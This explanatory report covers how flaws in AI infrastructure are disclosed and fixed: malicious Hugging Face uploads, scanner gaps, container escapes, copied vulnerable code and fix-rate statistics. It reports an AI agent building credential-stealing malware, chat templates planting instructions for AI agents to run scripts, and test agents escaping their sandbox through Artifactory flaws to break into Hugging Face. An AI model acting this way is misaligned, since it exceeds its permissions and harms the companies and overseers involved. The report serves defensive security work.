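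In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra. Many may use it safely, but someone has to check each one, and the maintainers of any unsafe library will have to write their own fix.

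## What happens when someone reports a malicious upload or a gap in a scanner?

Coordinated disclosure is a poor fit for malicious uploads. The hub can take the file down, but there is no flaw to patch, and secrecy mostly keeps people who have already downloaded the file from learning that it is malicious. A finder might reasonably give the hub a few hours to remove the file before publishing, but has no reason to wait 90 days.

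A gap in a model scanner, a tool that inspects model files for dangerous content, fits coordinated disclosure much better than a malicious upload does. Attackers may not know about the gap, and the scanner's developers can fix it, so an embargo makes sense unless attackers are already using the gap.

### Credential-stealing models on Hugging Face

On 24 November 2026, researchers at the software security company JFrog found a new Hugging Face account offering what looked like a small Llama model. The files contained code that stole passwords and keys from the user's machine if they were loaded with `trust_remote_code` turned on or in some other unsafe way. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

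JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and sent its own keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published another fake model. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two were fake models, nine were tests, and the names of the other two suggest the attacker meant them for stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The takedown probably also protected anyone who already had a copy of the code, because it sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on the hub.

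### Five infected GGUF models

Two days later, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that five of them, from two accounts, contained malicious GGUF files.

Two of the files had a Windows program hidden after the model's weights, in a part of the file that llama.cpp and similar software don't read. The program let an attacker control the computer remotely. Each file's chat template contained an instruction for the model to start every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. In the other three repositories, the template contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

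Loading these files did not by itself infect anyone, so the loaders had no bug in the usual sense, but their developers could still make them stricter. Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end. A similar check for GGUF would have blocked the two files with the hidden program, but not the other three.

The account behind those two files uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then changed the templates on the 26th. A user who read a template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong with it, although the hidden program was already in the file.

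When Düzgün published his findings on 27 November, all five repositories were still online and had 2,428 downloads. He calls these "victims" in his title, but explains in the post that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many users ran the command. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled the repositories by the next day for breaching its content policy, and puts the final count at 2,807. Some of the 379 extra downloads may have come from researchers examining the files.

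Publishing before the takedown was reasonable. Düzgün's post gave file names and digital fingerprints that people could use to check their computers, and the attackers already knew what they had uploaded.

### What Hugging Face told people who had the files

Published accounts of the GGUF case do not mention Hugging Face notifying people who had downloaded the models, though it may have written to some of them privately. Anyone it did not contact would have learned of the danger only from the press or by returning to a page that no longer worked.

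People who had already downloaded the files needed to be told, because a takedown doesn't remove a file from anyone's computer. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) warns that even the early downloads contain the hidden program. Without official advice, outsiders disagreed about what to do. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) told readers to delete the files, while KIberblick told them to delete nothing until they knew whether anyone needed it as evidence.

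The takedown also covered only one hub. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the malicious files still available from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. The file's fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published.

Package registries, which distribute software libraries much as hubs distribute models, have dealt with this problem for longer. PyPI, the main registry for Python, has a button on each project's page for reporting malware. Its administrators can quarantine a suspicious project, which stops people from installing it while they investigate. By the end of 2024 they had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, so they were rarely blocking harmless software.

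npm, the registry for JavaScript, replaces a malicious package with an empty placeholder, which keeps another attacker from taking the name. GitHub, which owns npm, publishes an advisory about the package. A developer who runs npm's audit command then gets a warning if her project uses it. OpenSSF also keeps a public database of malicious packages from PyPI, npm and other registries, with a number for each entry.

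These registries don't usually write to individual downloaders either, since most people download packages without logging in. They rely instead on the public record, which software can check automatically. A model hub could publish the same kind of record, with the fingerprint of each malicious file. Ollama could have used such a record to find its copy, and companies could use it to search their own machines. Hugging Face could also email people who were logged in when they downloaded the file.

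The best objection to publishing an advisory for every malicious upload is that there are too many. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign in which each page led people to software that steals their data. Nobody could write a careful advisory for every page, but a hub could generate a short entry with a name, date, fingerprint and reason whenever it disables something.

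Publishing the reason for a takedown would help in less obvious cases too. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In October 2026 it removed a model advertised for cyberattacks but left up several others with similar descriptions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, asked why and got no answer. Without a published reason, finders can't tell which reports will lead to a takedown.

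### Backdoored and leaky applications

Hubs also host small applications that let people try a model in a web browser. Hugging Face calls them Spaces. Each one runs its owner's code on the hub's machines, so a report may concern a mistake by the owner, a mistake by the hub or a deliberate attack.

In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, ModelScope and Replicate, which runs models for customers. They first learned how each platform worked by reading its documentation and open-source code, and by running a private test application that carried out any command they typed. They then collected the applications' code and built a tool, Insightor, to search it.

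Insightor traced text that a user typed into an application to see whether it could reach a function that runs commands, which might let an attacker take over the application. The tool flagged 1,442 places where this could happen. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and confirmed 83, which suggests about 400 real flaws in total. They ran these checks on copies they controlled to avoid attacking anyone else's application.

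If a finder had sent out the tool's results unchecked, nearly three in four reports would have been wrong. The same problem led MLflow and Apache to refuse reports from bounty platforms. Checking first is the considerate solution, but it is slow.

The researchers then had to find the owners. Microsoft, IBM and Replicate had security channels. Some other owners listed an email address, and for the rest the researchers posted a public request for contact details. They sent 643 emails in total, but they had found leaked passwords and keys in the code or files of 4,846 applications, so many owners probably heard nothing. A hub can already reach every account holder, and letting finders send private messages through the same channel would help a great deal.

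Gu and colleagues also found 27 applications that appeared to contain backdoors, some of them more than a year old. They reported these to the platforms, since an application's owner might be the attacker. The platforms had removed eight by the time of publication. That is a poor result, but some of the 27 hid their code in suspicious ways without an obvious backdoor, and a platform might reasonably want more proof before removing those.

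One backdoored application spread when another user duplicated it. Hugging Face records which applications are copies, so whoever handles a takedown can look for copies of the reported application. The owner of a copy may well be a victim and should get an explanation when the copy is removed.

Deleting an application can create a new danger. On Hugging Face, a deletion could free the application's web address for someone else to claim, and any website that had embedded the old application would then show its visitors whatever the new owner put there. The researchers found nine websites exposed in this way and managed to contact eight. They recommend limiting the reuse of important names, which would serve much the same purpose as npm's placeholders.

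Hugging Face fixed several of the platform flaws the researchers reported and paid them $2,369. But when the paper was published, it had not fixed a flaw that let other users read the logs of public applications, which sometimes contained keys and private prompts. The researchers had left this flaw out of their emails to application owners because it was still unfixed. Withholding an unfixed flaw is normal during an embargo, but the paper then described it in detail. An owner who had read only the email could still have believed that her logs were private.

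### Why lists of forbidden functions stay incomplete

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files with picklescan, an open-source tool. Picklescan reads the names of the functions a pickle would call, without loading the file, and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. A sample result in its documentation, copied by Socket, shows a warning about a file that calls `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Protect AI's ModelScan looks for similar dangers in more formats, including Keras files.

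The list of dangerous functions can never be complete, because Python comes with thousands of functions and each AI library adds more. Many can run code indirectly, even if their names sound harmless. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a really effective list would have to cover nearly every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

A scanner also has to read each file exactly as the loader does. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had missed. The files were slightly damaged, so picklescan failed to read them properly, but the harmful code would run before the loader reached the damage. ReversingLabs reported the models, and Hugging Face removed them within a day and changed picklescan to handle such files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by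 vulnerable pickles* quotes a ReversingLabs researcher who wrote that blacklists are "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), a study of pickle scanners, identified 22 ways in which five AI libraries load pickles. Existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. The study also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner tested missed 89% of the attacks that used them. A determined attacker therefore has many options, but these figures don't measure how much ordinary malware gets through, because the researchers were looking for functions that would get past scanners.

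Hugging Face has added other scanners, including JFrog's and Protect AI's, which examine uploaded models. Cisco says its version of the antivirus program ClamAV scans every public file. According to KIberblick, though, Hugging Face's documentation limits the virus scan to files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger than that. In Düzgün's tests, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the infected GGUF files.

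More scanners also mean more false alarms. *SafePickle* (2026) notes that existing tools often label harmless models as malicious, partly because they look only at coarse features of a file. To reduce these errors, JFrog's scanner analyses what the code in a file does. False alarms are one reason a scanner's warning shouldn't lead to an automatic takedown.

The alternative is to list what a file may do. Trail of Bits rebuilt the scanner in Fickling, its tool for examining pickles, around a list of permitted imports. PickleBall, the loader described earlier, applies the same idea with a separate list for each library. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, PickleBall blocked every malicious model, while the scanners they compared it with missed some models already known to be malicious.

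*SafePickle* objects that a scanner only reads a file, while a safe loader has to open it, so a mistake in the loader could let the attacker's code run. PyTorch's restricted mode had such a flaw. But a file that gets past a scanner usually goes to a loader anyway, so this is a better argument for using both than for avoiding safe loaders. PickleBall's main drawback is that it won't load one in five harmless models, which would lead many users to turn it off.

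### Is a scanner's miss a vulnerability?

Gaps in picklescan have often received CVE numbers. The security company Sonatype assigned four in early 2025, one for a dangerous module missing from its list and the others for files that picklescan skipped or misread. JFrog reported three more gaps that June. Coordinated disclosure worked well in that case, since picklescan's maintainer fixed the gaps in September and JFrog published the details in December. theorydelta's *PickleScan’s three CVSS 9.3 zero-days* (2026) gives the severity of each of the three as 9.3 out of 10.

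That score seems too high. It matches the score of the PyTorch flaw that let a model file run code in restricted mode, but picklescan doesn't run the code in the files it scans. For that to happen, the user still has to load the file unsafely.

Antivirus companies don't normally get a CVE number each time their product misses a new virus. Their products miss some every day, and the companies send out new detection rules automatically, often within hours, so customers couldn't act on a public record of each miss. picklescan's users, however, have to install a new version to get a longer blocklist. A CVE record gives them a reason to do so, especially if they use the scanner to decide which models to allow into their company.

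The list of dangerous functions is endless, and each one a scanner misses can become a separate advisory. GitHub's database already holds dozens of advisories about picklescan, many of them for a single missing function. Each is accurate, but together they make picklescan look unusually badly made, when any scanner that relies on a list of dangerous functions would have the same problem.

It would be better to reserve CVE numbers for cases where the scanner fails to read something the loader can read. There is some precedent for this from 2012, when researchers obtained dozens of CVE records for antivirus products that failed to recognise known malware after small changes to a file's structure. For missing functions, one advisory with each new version would be enough to tell users to update.

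| What went wrong | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner can't read a file that the loader can | The damaged pickles that ReversingLabs found | A fix and a CVE record |
| The list lacks a dangerous function | A harmless-sounding function that can run code | A longer list, with one advisory for each new version |
| The hub doesn't scan the file | A model above the size limit | A clear "not scanned" label on the file's page |
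| The scanner doesn't cover this kind of danger | Hidden instructions in a chat template | A different tool, and documentation that states the limit |

A finder who discovers a gap in picklescan should tell Hugging Face as well as the maintainer. Once the fix is ready, the hub can rescan its existing files, which may turn up malicious models that passed the first time. If the finder learned of the gap from a live malicious upload, she should report that file immediately rather than wait for the scanner's embargo to end.

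## How are flaws in inference services and evaluation infrastructure disclosed and fixed?

Inference providers often can't refuse to load a model file they don't trust, as an individual user can, because their business is to run the models that customers bring. If a customer's model is a pickle or comes with its own Python code, the provider is running a stranger's program on machines that also serve other customers. Providers therefore put each model in a container, which is meant to isolate it from everything else on the machine. If the container has a weak point, one customer may be able to read another's models, prompts and results.

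### Breaking out of a customer's container

Researchers at Wiz tested this by uploading malicious models to Hugging Face and Replicate. At Hugging Face, they used a pickle file that let them run commands inside the container. From there they reached the cloud's metadata service, which gives each machine its settings and credentials. They used the machine's credentials to get into the cluster of machines that ran models for many customers.

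Wiz published these findings in April 2024. Hugging Face said in a reply released at the same time that it had resolved all the issues, but it didn't say when they were reported or fixed. It also said it now used Wiz's products to look for flaws. The reply ended by asking researchers to disclose responsibly "to avoid potential legal liability", which is nearly the opposite of offering them a safe harbor.

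Hugging Face's earlier repair may not have covered the whole company. When AI agents broke into its dataset servers in July 2026, they also took credentials from the metadata service. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face did not block containers across the cluster from reaching that service until after the attack. A provider that receives a report about one service should check its others for the same weakness, since an outside finder usually can't.

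At Replicate, the Wiz researchers found that their container shared a network connection with another program, which led to a queue holding many customers' requests. By inserting commands into the connection, they could have read other people's prompts and changed the answers. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it before Wiz published its findings in May.

The software company SAP needed more than one attempt to fix flaws in AI Core, its service where customers train and run models. Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP made its first repair three weeks later. Wiz got around that repair within two weeks, and customers had no way to tell it from a complete one. SAP finished the work on 15 May, 111 days after the first report, and Wiz published its findings in July.

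Many providers also depend on the same software to keep customers apart. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets a container use a graphics chip, has had several flaws that allowed a malicious container to take over the machine it ran on. NVIDIA fixed one in September 2024, less than a month after Wiz reported it, but the fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA released another in February 2025. Wiz demonstrated a different container escape at a hacking contest that May, and NVIDIA released a patch in July. These flaws put customers of other companies at risk, and those customers had to trust their providers to install NVIDIA's patches.

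These cases are public mainly because the researchers wrote about them. OpenAI, for example, generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of how often such boundaries fail.

### Ray's missing login

Companies that run their own AI software can install patches themselves, provided the maker agrees that a flaw needs patching. In Ray, the interface for submitting jobs had no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the whole cluster. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, did not agree that this flaw, CVE-2023-48022, needed a patch.

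In November 2023, Anyscale announced fixes for four other reported flaws but declined to treat this one as a vulnerability. Ray is designed to run code that people submit, and its documentation told users to keep it inside a strictly controlled network. The CVE catalogue marked the flaw as disputed and included a note of Anyscale's objection in the record.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open interface since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. They stole passwords and keys and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo noted that some security tools had not warned companies about the flaw because it was disputed.

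Anyscale had a fair point, because Ray's job interface normally accepts connections only from the same machine unless someone opens it to others. But people who run clusters commonly do open it, and a login would have protected them from mistakes in their network settings. Anyscale responded to ShadowRay with a tool to check whether a cluster was exposed. Ray added an optional login in November 2025, two years after the dispute began. That same month, Oligo reported a second campaign and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet.

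Ray's maintainers also fixed a related flaw that month and gave it a CVE number. A malicious web page opened in Firefox or Safari could bypass Ray's check against browser requests and send jobs to a copy of Ray on the user's laptop. Hugging Face made much the same distinction with `trust_remote_code`.

A vendor can be right about its design and still leave users uninformed. Without changing its position, Anyscale could have published an advisory before the attacks telling administrators how to find an exposed cluster, roughly as it did afterward.

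### One flaw, many vendors

Wiz reported a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's program for serving models, on 15 May 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day and released a fix with three CVE numbers on 4 August, 81 days after the report.

The attack began with an oversized request, which made Triton return an error message containing the name of a private area of memory. An ordinary Triton feature then let the attacker use that name to read and change the memory, which could lead to control of the server without a password. The leaked name might look trivial on its own, so a finder who has worked out the rest of the chain should report the whole chain together.

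A change in one project can also create a flaw in another. vLLM lets some customers send prompts as tensors instead of text. PyTorch 2.8 turned off a check on one kind of tensor by default, so a malformed prompt could corrupt the server's memory. vLLM's maintainers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-62164, in version 0.11.1. If a finder had reported the problem only to PyTorch, its maintainers might have replied that the new default was deliberate.

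Copied code creates the most work for finders. In 2024 Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for building AI applications, used pickle to read messages arriving over a network. An attacker who could reach the right port could therefore run code. Meta switched to a safer format that October. Oligo then found the same pattern in other projects, sometimes because developers had copied whole files. One file in SGLang, another program for serving models, had a comment identifying vLLM as its source. Oligo published all the cases as ShadowMQ in November 2025.

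| Project | Response by November 2025 | CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON | CVE-2024-50050 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Fixed in version 0.18.2 | CVE-2025-23254 |
| vLLM | Left the old engine unfixed; a newer engine had replaced it by default | CVE-2025-30165 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Fixed | CVE-2025-60455 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fix | None |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research project) | No fix | None |

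Nobody keeps a list of the projects that have copied a piece of code. Package managers can show which programs install a library, but they don't record files pasted into a project. A finder has to search public code for the same lines and then write to each project separately.

Copied code also makes an embargo difficult. Meta's public fix showed attentive readers what to look for more than six months before NVIDIA and vLLM published their own records. If Meta had waited for every copy to be fixed, Llama Stack's users would have been exposed for longer. A coordinator could at least have asked Meta to delay its explanation of the flaw while someone searched for the most widely used copies. Projects that copy code could help by recording its source and watching that source's advisories.

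### How the companies disclosed the July 2026 break-in

An incident notice differs from a vulnerability report in that it discloses an actual break-in and goes to the people whose data or passwords may be at risk. They need it quickly, even if the investigation is incomplete. The break-in at Hugging Face required both a vulnerability report and an incident notice.

Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and published a notice about the attack three days later. It had already closed the flaws in its dataset servers, so an embargo on them would not have protected anyone on its own platform. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens. It said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data and didn't know which model had powered the attack. One reader commented on the notice to ask whether there was a feed for future ones.

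OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's conference talk, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that its models were responsible.

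According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If Hugging Face had that address by 17 July, the two companies could have discovered the connection three days earlier by comparing findings that day, while the agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal network. Companies tend to keep such details private during an investigation, but another company often needs them to recognise its own part in the incident.

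OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July. It said its models had escaped from a test through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetches software packages, but it didn't name the program, which still had no public fix. Disclosing the incident while keeping the vulnerability under embargo was sensible, although the description left attackers with a fairly short list of products to examine.

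OpenAI and Hugging Face initially gave different accounts of the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report explained the difference. The agents found users' credentials exposed online and also published a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets.

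On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a much fuller account. According to noze's summary, the timeline covered about 17,600 actions and identified fsspec, a library for reading files from many kinds of storage, as part of one route in. The 16 July notice had mentioned only a "template-injection in a dataset configuration". The new detail gave other companies that process strangers' datasets with fsspec a reason to check their systems. But readers can easily miss such a warning in a long incident report, and security tools can't match it to installed software as they can a CVE record.

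Hugging Face then corrected its account several times, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records. The whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, but only two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. The company had also said that five customer datasets contained the test answers, but it now said only that their names and files suggested a connection to the test. noze's summary still has the stronger wording, so readers who relied on early coverage may never see the correction.

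Fortune (2026) described strong pressure on OpenAI to publish its own full account, which it did on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI privately reports a flaw in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models did it, without naming Artifactory |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its timeline; JFrog releases fixes and 13 CVE records |
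| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory and says its models used four accounts on outside services |
| 30 July | Hugging Face corrects its account of who set up an outside test server |
| 12 August | JFrog publishes 25 more CVE records |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

### The flaws in Artifactory

JFrog's Artifactory stores and fetches software packages, and OpenAI used it to supply a few packages to its test machines without giving the machines internet access. On 26 June, agents found that they could submit a forged administrator credential to Artifactory and get back a valid one. OpenAI's security staff discovered the damage on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day.

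That was quick for a vulnerability report, but OpenAI had not yet understood the incident. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant that was. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out through Artifactory.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the case as a success for fast repair, stating that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" within two days of the first security event. This can be true only of the flaws that the companies knew about at the time. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company blocked the known route on 5 and 6 July, but agents kept finding new flaws until it removed Artifactory from the test environment on 20 July.

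One of the flaws, CVE-2026-66384, let an agent replace a trusted test program in Artifactory's storage with its own. The agent first tried this on 9 July, and JFrog published the fix 34 days later. JFrog rates the flaw as medium and says in its one-line summary only that a user "may write data outside the intended Docker cache path". An administrator deciding what to patch first would want to know that an attacker had already used the flaw. OpenAI disclosed this in its incident report, which came out two weeks later.

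JFrog published 43 CVE records for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August, compared with eight in all of 2024 and none in 2025. The agents did not use all of these flaws. OpenAI also had its models search for weaknesses during the review, and some records may come from other finders. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counted eight records in the July release that credit OpenAI staff. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) shows another. JFrog had assigned it a CVE number by 23 July and published it on 12 August.

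*JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models* noted that neither company had said which of the July flaws the agents had exploited, so outsiders couldn't yet tell which records mattered most. OpenAI's report later gave the CVE number of one flaw and described others in enough detail to suggest which records they match. For example, the forged pass fits CVE-2026-65616.

JFrog has since become more secretive about its fixes. In a release on 26 October, it fixed several high-severity flaws but withheld their CVE numbers until it had finished a "disclosure review", according to its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. It now requires customers to log in to get new versions. This secrecy gives customers time to upgrade before attackers learn the details. But Artifactory has many customers, and any of them could compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Administrators also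 have to justify an urgent upgrade without being able to say what it fixes.

### A test server that nobody seemed to own

The agents launched much of the attack from a test server on Modal, a company that runs customers' code in the cloud. Someone had put an application there for CyberGym, a public test of hacking skill, and left it accessible without a login. The agents took control of the application's container. Modal said its platform and the barriers between its customers had not been breached.

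On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the server was tied to CyberGym, which it called the project behind ExploitGym, the test OpenAI had been running. Hugging Face, however, said in a correction the next day that an unknown outsider had set up the server and added an entry point that the original CyberGym software doesn't have. It also said that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. The correction identified nothing for CyberGym's developers to patch.

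A CVE record would have been little use here, because the mistake existed on one server. The server's owner needed to be told, but outsiders couldn't identify them. Modal could contact the owner, who was its customer, and shut down the application if necessary. Inference providers should therefore accept reports about customers' servers as well as their own software, and pass reports about those servers on to the customers.

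Evaluation software is especially likely to cause this problem because it is often built to run whatever code a model writes, so strangers can run their own code on an open server. Researchers may also set up a server for a single experiment and forget about it. Developers of such software could require a password by default, which would avoid a dispute like the one Ray's makers had for two years.

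### Who reports a flaw that a model finds?

A model under test may find and exploit a flaw, then go on to the next task without reporting it. The organisation running the test has the record of what the model did, and may be the only one that knows the flaw exists. That organisation should report the flaw, even if another company trained the model or wrote the test.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which predates the incident, covers flaws that its AI agents find and flaws that the company discovers while using other people's software. A security engineer has to review any automated finding before it goes to the vendor, which should keep out the kind of poor reports that MLflow and Apache refused. When a model has actually broken into something, the review should be quick because the engineer has good evidence.

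OpenAI's disclosure policy sets no fixed date for publication. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. Project Zero responded to a similar surge in findings with shorter deadlines. Shorter deadlines make more sense for a flaw that a model found during a test, since another model may well find it soon.

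OpenAI may publish without the vendor's consent if there is "credible evidence of active exploitation". It is unclear from the policy whether exploitation by OpenAI's own models counts. OpenAI should have taken such exploitation into account in July, because the agents had left stolen data and attack files on public websites, where other people might have found them. JFrog needed to know about those files as well as the technical details to judge how long secrecy was likely to last.

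The policy deals with flaws in software, so it is less suited to the exposed passwords the agents also used, which belong to individual account holders. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the affected services directly. To receive reports from others, OpenAI has a bug bounty for vulnerabilities and a separate encrypted channel for incidents. People who use the incident channel must share information "unconditionally", which could deter a company that wants to limit who sees its evidence.

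Testers may miss some of the new flaws a model discovers because of how a test is scored. ExploitGym gives a model a program with a known flaw and hides a piece of text that the model can reach by breaking in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the public version checks that the model found the text and used the intended flaw, while OpenAI's internal version checked only for the text. A model that broke in through a new flaw would have passed OpenAI's test and failed the public one, but the tester couldn't have learned from either score that a real program needed a patch.

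Testers could use software to flag runs in which a model succeeded in an unexpected way, and have an engineer examine them. This would take time, and many of the unexpected successes would turn out to result from flaws in the test itself, which are also worth reporting to whoever maintains the test. If an outside evaluator runs the test for an AI developer, their contract should specify who contacts the vendor and how soon, so that a confidentiality clause doesn't prevent the flaw from being reported.

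## How many reported flaws get fixed, how fast, and has AI-driven bug finding changed that?

The largest study of flaws in open-source AI software suggests that maintainers fix only about half of them. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) draws on 6,427 reports sent to Huntr. Maintainers of AI projects had fixed 50.5% of the flaws, and a report took 85.7 days on average to get through review. Maintainers of other open-source projects had fixed 99.7%. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) was missing 44.4% of the CVE numbers assigned to flaws in the AI projects.

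Ayala and Garcia take the low fix rate as a sign that flaws in AI software are harder to patch. Their results are preliminary and come from a conference poster. Ayala's conference talk, *Highlighting the Uniqueness and Prevalence of OSS AI/ML Vulnerabilities*, covers the same themes, but no full paper appears to have followed. The gap between the two fix rates is large, but the two groups of reports mostly aren't comparable.

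### Huntr changed between the two groups

The reports about other software date from September 2021 to September 2023, and most of those about AI projects came later, up to February 2025. Protect AI bought Huntr in August 2023, then dropped projects unrelated to AI and raised some rewards as much as tenfold.

Huntr also wanted to publish more reports. In an FAQ about the takeover, it said its first goal was a better review process that would let it publish a report even if the maintainer didn't respond. Before then, a report that a maintainer ignored probably stayed private. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025) studied Huntr's older reports in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* and note that unreviewed reports generally stay out of public view. The older group would therefore contain mostly reports that a maintainer had answered, and maintainers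 who answer are probably also more likely to fix the flaw.

Huntr later began publishing flaws after 90 days whether or not they had been fixed, so the count came to include unfixed flaws that would previously have stayed hidden. This change could explain much of the drop from 99.7% to 50.5%, even if maintainers behaved as before.

Maintainers also had less time to fix the newer flaws. They had about two years for a flaw reported in autumn 2021, but about three months for one from November 2024. Ayala and Garcia also collected some reports that reviewers had marked as informative, not applicable or spam. They calculated the fix rate only for reports with a severity rating, but this may not have excluded them all.

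A fairer study would compare flaws reported in AI and non-AI projects during the same months and check whether each flaw had been fixed a year after its report. Because Huntr stopped covering non-AI projects after the takeover, the reports would have to come from before August 2023 or from another platform.

The 50.5% figure is still useful to people who run AI software, because it means that only about half the flaws Huntr published in AI projects during this period had a fix when they were published.

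### A review time set by a timer

The average review time of 85.7 days is close to Huntr's 90-day publication date, which may not be a coincidence. About 82% of the AI reports took between one and three months, and only 2% took two weeks or less. Among the older reports that Ayala and colleagues studied, about half of those with a CVE number were finished within two weeks.

The 90-day timer is a more likely explanation than flaw difficulty for so many reviews ending at nearly the same time. More difficult flaws might slow reviewers down, but would be unlikely to produce such similar end times. Ayala and Garcia list report and disclosure dates among their data, but no fix date. A flaw that a maintainer fixed in a week and one that nobody looked at could therefore both have counted as taking about 90 days.

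### CVE numbers missing from the national database

The finding about missing CVE numbers is more solid, though the cause is less clear. In the earlier study, the NVD was missing 24 of the 1,647 CVE numbers from bounty reports, or less than 2%. Ayala and Garcia partly blame NIST, the US agency that runs the database, because it fell behind on new records in 2024.

Some CVE records may also be missing because an organisation reserved a number but hasn't published the record. Ayala and colleagues asked MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, about 47 missing numbers and learned that delays by the issuing organisations accounted for about two thirds of them. Huntr issued many of its own numbers, so it may have caused some of the gaps in the AI data.

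These gaps matter because many automatic alerts depend on the database. GitHub, for example, gets most of the information for its warnings about vulnerable libraries from the NVD. A critical flaw in dompdf, a tool for making PDF files, received a CVE number in 2021 but still had no public record two years later. By then, 61 of the 100 most popular projects that used dompdf still allowed a vulnerable version.

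### Fix times at Chrome and the Zero Day Initiative

Better figures exist for vendors outside AI. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports median fix times based on Chrome's public bug tracker and the Zero Day Initiative's advisories.

Between 2020 and 2023, Chrome took a median of 50 days to fix a flaw reported by an outsider. The median was 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they came with better evidence or concerned simpler bugs.

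In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, the yearly median time from report to published advisory has stayed between 96 and 119 days since 2016. The Initiative gives vendors 120 days, so the typical vendor uses most of the time it gets. This supports Project Zero's view that deadlines affect how fast vendors work, although the Initiative may also hold back an advisory for a while after the fix is ready.

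These figures measure different things, so they do not establish that AI projects are slower than Chrome but faster than the Zero Day Initiative's vendors.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 85.7 days, AI projects on Huntr | Time from the report to the end of review, probably publication | Reports that never became public |
| Median of 36 to 45 days, Chrome in 2026 | Time from an outsider's report to the fix | Flaws without a fix |
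| Yearly medians of 96 to 119 days, Zero Day Initiative | Time from the report to the release, for fixed flaws | Flaws the vendor didn't fix, such as the one in Transformers' Megatron-GPT2 loader |
| 50.5%, AI projects on Huntr | Share of published flaws with a fix | How long each fix took |

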